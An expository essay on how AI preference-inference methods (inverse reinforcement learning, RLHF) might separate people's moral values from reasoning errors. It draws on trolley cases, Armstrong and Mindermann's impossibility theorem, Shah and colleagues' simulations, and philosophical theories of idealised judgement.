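# Telling moral values from reasoning errors when inferring human preferences

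## What has to be told apart, and the trolley cases

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they say and do. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all attempt it, and it matters to artificial intelligence because developers want machines to act on people's wishes without a complete written list of them. The task is hard mainly because people don't always choose what they value. They act on false beliefs, plan badly, give in to temptation, and hold some moral opinions that they will later outgrow. Inferring a person's values therefore requires separating the choices that express those values from those that come from mistakes.

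Two cases from moral philosophy show how hard it can be to tell a moral value from a reasoning error. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many people would throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Many of the same people would refuse to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path to save the five. Acting would kill one person and save five in both cases, so the number of deaths cannot explain the refusal. The refusal might express something these people care about, or it might be a mistake.

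### Where the cases come from

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. She compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot assumed that we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but that most of us would be appalled if the judge had the innocent man executed.

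Foot's driver kills somebody whichever way he steers. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson removed that feature in a 1976 paper, which the course notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* quote at length. In her version, the driver has died of shock, and a passenger, Frank, can turn the trolley onto a spur where one person stands or do nothing and let the five die. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a later collection of essays, traces the case of the man on the footbridge to the same paper.

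Thomson (1985) returned to both cases in *The Trolley Problem*. In the *switch case*, a passer-by sees the driver faint and can reach the switch. Thomson thought that the passer-by may throw it. In the *footbridge case*, you are an expert on trolleys and know that a very heavy weight in its path will certainly stop the trolley. The only such weight available is a very large man leaning over the railing beside you, and a little shove would send him over. Everyone Thomson had asked about this case said that you may not shove him.

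### Four readings of the refusal

Take one person who throws the switch and refuses to push. She may refuse because of a value: she holds that nobody may use another person merely as a means. Thomson, starting from a remark of Kant's, considers a test for "using" someone. Imagine that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts, and ask whether the agent could still save the five. In the switch case the agent could, because an empty side track serves just as well. On the footbridge the agent could not, because without the man's body nothing stops the trolley. A person who cares about this difference has not miscounted anything. (Thomson herself thought the test too simple and looked to rights instead.)

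She may also refuse because she doubts that the push will work, even though the story stipulates that it will. Foot remarked that outside the thought experiment a driver could rarely be sure of killing the lone workman, who might cling to the side of the tunnel as the tram went by. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, makes a similar complaint about using these cases to think about self-driving cars, since the results of a car's actions can never be predicted with certainty.

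But the doubt can explain the refusal by itself only if it is large. Suppose the push is sure to kill the man and stops the trolley with probability *p*. The expected number of deaths is 1 + 5(1 − *p*) if she pushes and 5 if she refuses, so pushing gives the lower number whenever *p* is greater than 1/5. A person who cared only about the number of deaths would therefore refuse only if she thought the push had less than a one-in-five chance of working. Milder doubts could still matter to someone who also gave weight to a rule against killing.

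Her refusal may instead reflect a limit of reasoning. The thought of pushing a man to his death with her own hands alarms her, and her alarm overrides a calculation she would accept in a calmer moment. On this reading, the refusal is like a flinch, and she would later disown it.

Or her moral learning may be unfinished. She grew up with a rule against pushing people, it worked well in every situation she met, and she has never had to work out what the rule is for or when it stops applying. Her facts and reasoning may both be correct, but she lacks the experience that would refine the rule.

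The four readings predict different things about what happens when she learns more:

| Why she refuses | She comes to believe that the push will work | She gets a calm hour to think | She gains years of moral experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | Still refuses | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| Doubt about the push | Now favours pushing | Still refuses, unless thinking removes the doubt | Still refuses, unless experience removes the doubt |
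| Alarm | Still refuses | Now favours pushing, and calls the refusal a lapse | Depends on whether the alarm fades |
| Unfinished moral learning | Still refuses | Probably still refuses | May change either verdict |

The last cell contains "either verdict" because moral learning need not end with everyone willing to push. In 1985, for example, Thomson held that the bystander may throw the switch, but Lillehammer records that she later came to deny it. An observer who watched only for the footbridge refusal to disappear would have missed that change.

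More than one reading can also be true of the same person. She may both hold the value and feel the alarm, in which case an hour to calm down would leave her less upset but no more willing to push. Until she learns something more, all four readings fit what she does on the bridge equally well.

### Values, errors and considered judgements

A *value judgement* expresses what a person cares about or thinks is right, and the person would still make it with better information or reasoning. For example, someone who chooses not to read a friend's diary, even though they know nobody would find out, is acting on a value judgement.

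A *bounded-rationality error* is a choice or judgement that departs from the person's own values because their attention, memory, time or reasoning is limited. The Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, a research grant summary, gives the example that people often plan worse routes than Google Maps does because they cannot compare as many paths. A driver who takes a slow route for this reason has not shown a preference for it.

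Ignorance leads to similar trouble even when the reasoning is sound. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a diner whose roundabout route makes sense if she is heading for a noodle shop and does not know that it has closed. False beliefs can also shape what people say they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' preferences about their education, and that these preferences change when somebody corrects the theories. It also proposes that AI systems should at least not worsen such factual errors, and explicitly excludes moral disagreement from that requirement. Following the proposal therefore requires telling factual errors from moral disagreement, which is also the difficulty in the footbridge case.

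A *developmental error* is a judgement that a person holds only because their moral or practical learning is unfinished. For example, a teenager believes that honesty requires him to tell his friends every fault he sees in them, and drops the belief after a few years of friendships. He had been paying attention and reasoning well enough, and no single fact would have corrected him.

Finally, a *considered judgement* is a judgement that a person makes with relevant information, under conditions good for thinking, and stands by on reflection. A daughter makes one if she visits several care homes, talks to her father and his doctor, sleeps on the decision, and still thinks a month later that the move was right. Considered judgements are good evidence of a person's values, but they can be mistaken about those values. The teenager, for example, might have defended his view of honesty calmly and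 with all the facts he had asked for.

### The promise and the party

These categories are hard to apply, even when no lives are at stake. Owain Evans, who studies how machines could learn human preferences, gave an example in an interview for *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018). You have promised to clean the house, but a friend invites you to a party at the last minute and you can't resist. Evans asks, "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?"

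Each reading of the footbridge case has a counterpart here. You may value spontaneity above a tidy house, and would consistently say so. You may have wrongly believed that your flatmate no longer minded about the cleaning. You may have been tempted by an evening out, even though you care more about keeping your promise. Or you may be nineteen and not yet have learned how breaking your word harms other people.

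Asking you the next morning would help, but less than you might hope. Davey describes people who, before bed, want to get up early and exercise, but who want to stay under the covers when the cold, dark morning comes. Psychologists and economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that what a person wants for a future moment differs from what they want when it arrives. If you regret the party over breakfast, the regret is evidence that going was a mistake. But at breakfast you no longer want to go to the party and you have a messy kitchen to clean, so we need a further argument for giving the morning's judgement more weight than the evening's.

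### What a machine tries to infer

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program watches a person and infers the score that the person seems to be trying to raise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car. The program estimates how much each feature of good driving should count from records of human drivers, instead of engineers setting those weights by hand.

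A *reward function* gives a number for how good each action in each situation is for the agent, and it represents the agent's values. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every situation. The *planner* is the process, with its biases and limits, that turns the reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as *p*(*R*) = π, where *p* is the planner, *R* the reward function and π the policy. A program that watches a person can observe at most π, but has to infer both *R* and *p*.

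Suppose that your reward function gives the party 0.8 and the cleaning 0.3, and that your planner picks the higher number. You go to the party. Now suppose that the cleaning gets 0.8 and the party 0.3, but your planner triples the weight of any immediate pleasure. The party then counts for 0.9, and you go to it again. You acted on your values in the first case and against them in the second, but your behaviour was the same. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such pairs of planner and reward function cannot be told apart by observing behaviour alone. Ng and Russell's definition avoids the question by assuming that the behaviour is optimal, which implies that anyone who breaks a promise for a party values the party more.

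The problem also arises for programs that learn from people's stated choices. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that this method replaces values with preferences. A rater short of time may prefer the more confident answer without checking it, so her preference is weak evidence of how much she cares about the truth. Developers usually allow for such lapses with a single fixed number for how reliably people choose what they value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises this approach because human biases are systematic and vary with context.

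### Two ways to go wrong

Much of the reason to infer a reward function, rather than simply copy what people do, is that a reward function carries over to new situations. Ng and Russell, as The Gradient quotes them, called it the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A copied policy is of little use on a road unlike any in the records, but a program that has inferred the drivers' goals can work out a new route. Mistakes in the reward function also carry over, and a more capable program will pursue the mistaken goals more effectively.

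One kind of mistake is an *embedded confusion*, a human error that the learner has recorded as a value and then acts on. Evans and colleagues describe a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what the person values. If such a program did the household shopping, it would order more cigarettes before the person ran out.

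Something similar has happened with recommendation systems. Davey recounts that Zeynep Tufekci, a professor at the University of North Carolina, watched videos of Trump rallies to learn about his appeal to voters, and YouTube's autoplay then began to offer her white nationalist propaganda and Holocaust denial. Her case is not an exact match, because she was doing research and had no weakness for the system to exploit. But the system treated her viewing as a sign of what she wanted and offered her something more extreme.

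A designer who worries about embedded confusions will want the program to correct people's choices before learning from them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes such a correction but warns that it risks paternalism if a language model decides what is true despite people's explicit feedback. The program could discard a value along with the errors. This loss is worst for a *transferable value*, one that should guide decisions in situations unlike those where it was learned.

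Suppose that a program classifies the footbridge refusal as alarm and discards it, but infers from the switch case that one death is better than five. It is later used to advise a hospital in a case that Thomson calls Transplant. Five patients will die today without new organs, and a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up could supply them all. The surgeon asks him to give up his organs, and he refuses. The program's reward function still ranks operating higher, since one death saves five. Everyone Thomson asked about this case said that the surgeon may not operate. If the footbridge refusal expressed a value, taking it into account could have led the program to the same answer.

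## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

The hospital program went wrong when it classified a refusal as alarm. Armstrong and Mindermann show that more observation need not prevent such a mistake. They assume that the observer already has an accurate model of the world and the person's whole policy. It can predict everything she does, so watching her for longer would add no information. It still cannot tell which parts of her policy come from her values and which from her planner's mistakes.

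### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann limit rewards to numbers between −1 and 1. They call a planner-reward pair (*p*, *R*) *compatible* with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π, so each compatible pair is a possible explanation of the behaviour of someone who follows π.

Their Theorem 1 has two halves. First, for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Second, for every planner *p* and every policy π that *p* can produce, there is a reward function *R* such that *p*(*R*) = π. This follows from the meaning of "can produce". So even complete knowledge of what a person does rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that could never produce the behaviour.

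The planner in the proof is a strange account of a human being. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs like this, which fit the behaviour perfectly but are useless as accounts of what someone wants:

- The *indifferent planner* returns π whatever the reward function, and the reward function is zero everywhere. On this account, the person cares about nothing and behaves as she does anyway.
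- The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. She wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake.
- The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. She always picks the option she likes least.

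Researchers already knew that rewards are hard to determine even when people choose well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the economists' version of the problem. In the standard model, the frequencies of two actions *a* and *a*′ in a situation *s* determine only the difference between their long-run values: log(π(*a*|*s*)/π(*a*′|*s*)) = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *Q*(*s*,*a*′). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the ambiguity that remains in the rewards. We can assign any number to each situation, then adjust the reward for each step by adding the (discounted) number for the situation a person enters and subtracting the number for the one she leaves, and the model will predict the same behaviour.

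Those additions cancel out over time, so they don't change which policy is best. An unknown planner is a much bigger problem because it leaves open which of two actions the person really prefers. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove much of the usual ambiguity, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this may not work for an agent that makes systematic mistakes.

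They measure the possible damage by *regret*, the value of the best policy for a reward function minus the value of the policy the machine follows: Reg(π, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*^π(*R*). Using a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible for any policy and any reward function. The machine cannot rule out that reward function, since every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

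The factor of one half comes from pairing each reward function *R* with its negative, −*R*. A policy that earns 10 under *R* earns −10 under −*R*, so its regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for *R*. At least one regret must therefore be half the gap or more. If the machine has a single choice between two actions, tossing a fair coin keeps its regret to half the gap under both reward functions, and no policy can guarantee less.

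### Four accounts of one refusal

Consider the person who diverts the trolley but refuses to push. Suppose each death counts −0.1 and using someone as a means counts a further −0.8. The table gives four planner-reward pairs that yield exactly her policy.

| Her reward function | Her planner | Divert / leave alone | Push / refuse | What a machine would do with this reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
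| Counts lives and forbids using people | Picks the higher number | −0.1 / −0.5 | −0.9 / −0.5 | Divert, refuse to push |
| Counts lives only | Picks the higher number, but freezes when it would have to attack someone by hand | −0.1 / −0.5 | −0.1 / −0.5 | Divert, push |
| Gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to anything else | Picks the higher number | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Divert, refuse to push |
| The first reward function with its signs reversed | Picks the lower number | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.5 | Leave the five to die, push |

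A machine that adopted the last reward function would do the opposite of what she does in both cases. A machine rewarded for doing whatever she does would imitate her everywhere, including her lapses. The first two rows, which describe a value and a bounded-rationality error, would lead the machine to different actions on the footbridge.

Giving her a calm hour to think would not settle which of these two explanations is right. Suppose she then favours pushing. If alarm explains her earlier refusal, the hour has removed an error. But if she really does forbid using people, an hour of clever argument may have led her to an answer that conflicts with a principle she still holds. Her full policy already includes what she does after a calm hour, and Theorem 1 applies to that policy too. To count the change as a correction, we have to assume that people judge better when they are calm, which is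 reasonable but is not something we learned from watching her.

### Simpler explanations do not win

Some of these accounts look contrived, so an obvious response is to prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann expected this response because a preference for simplicity overcomes similar impossibility results in many other learning problems. They measure a pair's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

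The argument has two steps. First, a program that contains any compatible pair can produce the policy with one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Second, a program that contains the policy can build each degenerate pair with a few more short instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does". So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair, however complicated the person is.

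The sign-reversed pair is even easier to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planer by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Applying −*p* to −*R* therefore gives *p*(*R*), which is the original policy, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. A preference for simpler explanations therefore barely helps distinguish someone who wants to protect people and usually succeeds from someone who wants to harm them and usually fails.

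These results depend on the programming language. The shortest programs in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like. We could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single character 0 and every other pair needs an enormous program. The simplest pair would then be the right one, but only because we designed the language that way. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the basic instructions lengthen a program by no more than a small amount *c*. Defining what makes a language reasonable is itself an open problem.

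Even a small *c* can matter, because under the usual simplicity rule each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, and ten bits would make it about a thousand times less likely. If the reasonable pair happened to be the simplest, a few bits could make it much more probable than the others. But that advantage would come from how the language handles minus signs, and would not be evidence about the woman on the bridge.

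Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one of these pairs in some situations and another in the rest.

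They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. In experiments on *anchoring*, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much they will pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong makes the more general claim that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her full policy.

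But more information doesn't always mean a longer program. A formula can be shorter than the list of numbers it generates, yet contain information about how they arose that the list lacks. Similarly, the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might be one that contains her actual goals and biases. This is a good reason to doubt the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the sign-reversed pair, which would still be almost as short.

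### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described much the same obstacle without the theorems. In what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*, a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version far from solved.

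His explanation starts from the usual engineering practice of judging a model by how accurately it predicts. A perfectly accurate model of a person would let a machine imitate her but not do better than her. To do better, the machine needs an error model, which specifies which parts of her behaviour to discard and therefore which to keep. The error model, he writes, "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Its predictions cannot show whether it is right, because two error models that attribute different values to her may predict exactly the same actions.

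Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave more or less rationally. He doubts that such models will work for designing a city or running a company. The footbridge case offers only two options, but it resembles designing a city more than driving, because people disagree about what would count as a mistake.

### People agree about who is being irrational

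We routinely tell values from errors in everyday life. We notice that a friend wants to stop smoking and keeps failing, and other people who know him usually agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if the theorem holds, we can only do this because we share assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these *normative assumptions*, and observing behaviour cannot supply them.

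Armstrong tries to identify some of these assumptions in *Normative assumptions*. One is that people's stated regrets are accurate. When someone says they knew a decision was wrong when they made it, we count the decision as a lapse. Anyone who trusts a person's judgement in the morning over their choice at the party relies on an assumption of this kind.

Armstrong gives another example by varying the anchoring experiment. In the original version, buyers offer more after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In a second version, the vendor compliments or insults the buyer before the sale. In a third, the buyer also knows that the exchange and the price will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong expects the vendor's manners to change the price too. He would call the effect of the random number a bias, the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, and the effect of the private insult something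 in between. Yet in all three versions, the price would change because of a detail unrelated to the goods. He concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about which details should not matter.

The trolley cases have the same structure. The numbers of deaths are the same, but one detail changes people's verdict. Anyone who calls refusing to push the man an error is claiming that using his body to stop a trolley, or pushing him by hand, should not matter when five lives are at stake.

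Even the textbook proofs of irrationality depend on an assumption about what people value. In a *money pump*, someone with circular preferences accepts a series of trades that brings her back to where she started, but with less money. A commenter on Armstrong's essay points out that this would be rational if she enjoyed making the trades. We call it a mistake because we assume that people don't value trading for its own sake.

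The agreement is real, but it doesn't refute the theorem, prove that the shared assumptions are correct, or give them to a machine. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong suggests that people apply these assumptions through an evolved ability to model others by empathy. A machine without that ability could predict human behaviour perfectly and conclude that humans are fully rational without being wrong about any fact.

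People also agree less than this reply requires. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky, who found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Agreement is weakest where a machine would have to rely on it most, as with refusing to push, which many people defend, whereas hardly anyone defends anchoring.

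Asking people to label their own errors would add evidence, but it would still require assumptions. People mislead others and misjudge themselves, as Armstrong notes, so someone would have to label which of their answers to trust, and those labels would also be human judgements.

### Looking inside the head

The theorem concerns outward behaviour, so the workings of the brain might provide the missing evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house and calls. Bob is playing very confidently, but only an unlikely pair of tens would let him beat her. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win big. Her reward function in the second case is the exact negative of her reward function in the first.

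Suppose Alice is a computer program whose code we can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. Another version estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is *below* one half. Both versions call in this hand, but the first seems to want money and the second seems to want Bob.

This improves on watching her play, but it works only if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and a brain contains no labelled variables. If a neuroscientist found heavy activity in an area linked to fear when someone refused to push, the neuroscientist would still have to decide whether the fear was distorting that person's judgement or was part of how they recognise a wrong.

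Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine whose preferences stay ambiguous even when we know its complete program. The machine presses button 0. If an outsider presses a button marked X, the machine switches to pressing button 1, and another press of X switches it back. Perhaps the machine wants to press button 0 and X coerces it. Perhaps it wants to press button 1 and X frees it from an annoying obligation. Or perhaps X changes which button gives it pleasure.

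A reader of the essay objected that such a machine, like a retractable pen, has no values. The objection seems fair, so the example alone cannot show that human brains would be as ambiguous. Armstrong replied that random considerations sway many human values in much the same way, at least those that people have not examined closely. If so, a complete brain scan would not determine all of our values. It could still exclude many explanations that fit our behaviour, if we knew what the parts of the brain represent.

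### Learning the planner from known goals

An observer could also learn how someone plans from tasks where the person's goal is clear, as economists sometimes do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a server in a game who gets 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Knowing these payoffs makes it easier to infer the server's beliefs from their choices.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around small grids containing rewards and penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each agent also had a version that made random errors. A neural network learned each agent's planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred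 the rewards behind another 1,000 demonstrations.

The researchers scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing it. The average score was 89.5% of the maximum when they learned the planner, 67.0% when they assumed that every agent was perfectly rational, and 79.7% when they assumed *Boltzmann rationality*, meaning that an agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. But the neural network was an imprecise planner. For the perfectly rational agent, it scored 86.9%, while an exact model of that agent scored 98.1%.

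Shah and colleagues also tried a method that used no known rewards. It instead assumed that the agents were close to optimal, by first training the network to imitate an optimal planner. This method scored 86.2% for the perfectly rational agent, but about zero when they left out the first step. The theorem would lead us to expect this, because without that step the program could not distinguish an agent that maximises a reward function from one that minimises its negative.

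One version without this step still predicted behaviour better than any other method. It correctly predicted 72.4% of the rational agent's moves on rearranged grids, and no other method got above 63.6%. Yet the reward function it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum, so Christiano's warning about accurate models holds even in this toy world.

These were simple simulations with no human participants, and the method assumes that a person plans the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, how somebody plays chess will not show how alarm affects her on a footbridge. A closer comparison would be an emergency in which she has to shove a stranger out of the path of a car to save him. If she freezes, the alarm explanation becomes more plausible, and if she shoves him at once, it becomes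 less plausible. Both inferences assume that she wants the stranger to live and that she plans the same way in both situations.

### Better and worse assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. But some premises are better than others. Theorem 1 covers all possible planners, including many that nobody would attribute to a person, and modest assumptions exclude a lot of them. Assuming that people usually do better than chance by their own standards rules out the sign-reversed pair, and assuming that they sometimes make mistakes rules out the reward for whatever they do. Neither assumption distinguishes a principle against using people from a planner that fails under alarm, so the footbridge case needs a more specific assumption.

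Assumptions also differ in how badly they fail. In the simulations by Shah and colleagues, assuming perfect rationality earned 87.3% of the maximum reward when the agent was perfectly rational, but only 8.5% when the agent added random noise to its choices. Assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 73.9% and 90.7% for the same two agents, so it was much safer when the type of agent was unknown. The researchers could make this comparison because they had written the agents' reward functions. We don't know the reward function of the woman on the footbridge, so anyone who proposes an assumption about her has to justify it.

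## Deciding what will count as an error

To justify an assumption about the woman's errors, we first have to say what would make her refusal an error. There are at least five possible standards. Her refusal might rest on a false belief about the facts. It might conflict with a principle she accepts. She might give it up if she were fully informed and reasoning well. It might have come about in a way that gives us no reason to trust it. Or the moral view behind it might be false, as a matter of moral fact. Her refusal can be an error by one standard and not by another, and we can't tell which standard is right by watching her, so choosing one is itself a normative assumption.

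### False factual beliefs

The narrowest standard counts a judgement as an error if it depends on a false factual belief and the person would drop the judgement on learning the truth. In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

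The best argument for the standard is that correcting this mistake leaves Fred's aims unchanged. The learner doesn't have to judge whether diamonds are worth having. It can check Fred's belief by opening the boxes, and Fred will probably agree that he guessed wrong.

The drawback is that this standard counts few things as errors. It doesn't count a refusal that comes from alarm or from unfinished moral learning. It can also mislead when someone does have a false belief. If the woman wrongly doubts that the push will work and also objects to using the man, she will still refuse once the doubt is gone. The learner therefore has to know both that she has a false belief and what she would say without it.

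Her doubt in the trolley cases, however, would probably be right on a real bridge. If a learner "corrected" her refusal and applied that correction to a real railway, it would replace her good sense with an assumption made for a thought experiment.

A defender can accept all of this. The learner should check the person's beliefs against the situation in which the learner will act. A narrow standard seldom discards a real value, but it will leave many embedded confusions in place.

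### Conflict with a principle she accepts

Under a broader standard, a judgement is an error if it contradicts a principle the person accepts. Suppose a headteacher believes her school should admit children strictly by how close they live, but she admits a friend's son ahead of a girl who lives nearer. She has made a mistake by her own rule, and an observer can point this out without having any view about school admissions.

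The difficulty is that a contradiction shows only that something has to go. Consider three claims that the woman on the footbridge might accept:

- When people will die whatever you do, you should do whatever leaves the fewest dead.
- Pushing the man would leave the fewest dead.
- You should not push the man.

Any two of these rule out the third. She could give up the refusal, but she could also give up the principle, which she may have accepted only because she was thinking about the switch. Thomson once approved of throwing the switch, but she eventually changed her mind about that case and not about the footbridge. A learner that always keeps the principle and discards the verdict assumes that people know their principles better than they know particular cases. Often they know their principles less well, because they arrived at them by generalising from a few cases.

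The natural response is to ask her. In experiments, psychologists have shown people conflicts of this kind and recorded which side they revise. Her answer will be good evidence if she gives it calmly and knows the relevant facts, but much weaker evidence if she is tired or wants to please the experimenter. So we need to specify when her answer should count.

### What she would think if she knew more and reasoned better

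Under idealisation, a judgement is an error if the person would give it up once she was fully informed and reasoning well. Anyone who defines a value judgement as one that a person would keep with better information and reasoning has already adopted this standard.

The standard tries to keep two attractive ideas. One is that a person's good depends on something in her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, raises the worry that she might otherwise have no reason to take an interest in it. The other is that people can be wrong about their good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, although they are incompatible and the marriage would make her unhappy. He also imagines that he has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want it, though he would love it.

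Philosophers have described the idealised judge in several ways, which matter here because they treat the footbridge differently.

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth imagined an observer who knows every non-moral fact and can vividly picture all of them. The observer is consistent and has no personal stake or emotions directed at particular people, such as jealousy or personal hatred. On Firth's account, an act is wrong if this observer would disapprove of it. Dread of shoving *this* man would not affect the observer, but a general horror of using people might. Because the observer isn't modeled on any particular person, we learn more from the test about whether pushing is wrong than about what this woman values.

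In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls started from the judgements people actually make. He set aside those we make hesitantly, when we are upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain from the answer, and called the rest our considered judgements. We then compare these with general principles and keep revising whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. His method would exclude a frightened refusal on the bridge but include the same refusal made calmly, which could then give us reason to reject a principle about minimising deaths. Rawls gave no formula for how much weight judgements and principles should each get.

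Richard Brandt proposed a more psychological test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, while nobody tries to sway her with praise, blame or rewards. Brandt called this *cognitive psychotherapy* and counted a desire as rational if it survived. The woman would keep picturing the five workmen, the man and the fall until her reaction settled. But a deeply rooted prejudice might survive this too, and a decent scruple might fade through repetition alone, as a medical student stops minding the sight of blood.

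Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), turned the idealised self into an adviser. On his account, your good is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of you would want you to want in your actual situation. This avoids a problem with asking what the informed self wants for itself. If it knew every street in the city, it would not need a map, but it would want you to carry one.

Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to humanity. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on our *coherent extrapolated volition*, meaning what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his definition, we would also have grown up further together, and our wishes count only where they converge and support each other. Agreement is not decided by majority vote alone, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak,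 confused one held by 60%.

The clause about the people we wish we were can exclude something a person has decided to do. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Suppose we could inspect Fred's mind and found that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition, mainly because of the person Fred wants to become.

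Yudkowsky also suggested three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. When spread and muddle are too high, the machine should stop guessing and either leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut down. Distance should weaken a recommendation to act much more than it weakens a warning, so a forecast that the woman would favour pushing after centuries of reflection should do little to justify pushing today. When one person extrapolates a friend's wishes, Yudkowsky would go no further than the friend readily accepts, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer stands.

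### Objections to the ideal self

Before he defended idealisation in 2009, Sobel attacked its best-known form, which identifies a person's good with the preferences she would have if fully informed. He called this unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994). Murphy (1999) quotes his reason, which is that the limits we idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, part of what life is like for a monk who has never wanted any other is not having thirty other lives to compare it with. An adviser who remembered all thirty could not also know the monk's life as the monk does. Similarly, a mind that could foresee every consequence might feel no horror at killing, but this would not show that the horror was a mistake in people who cannot foresee them all.

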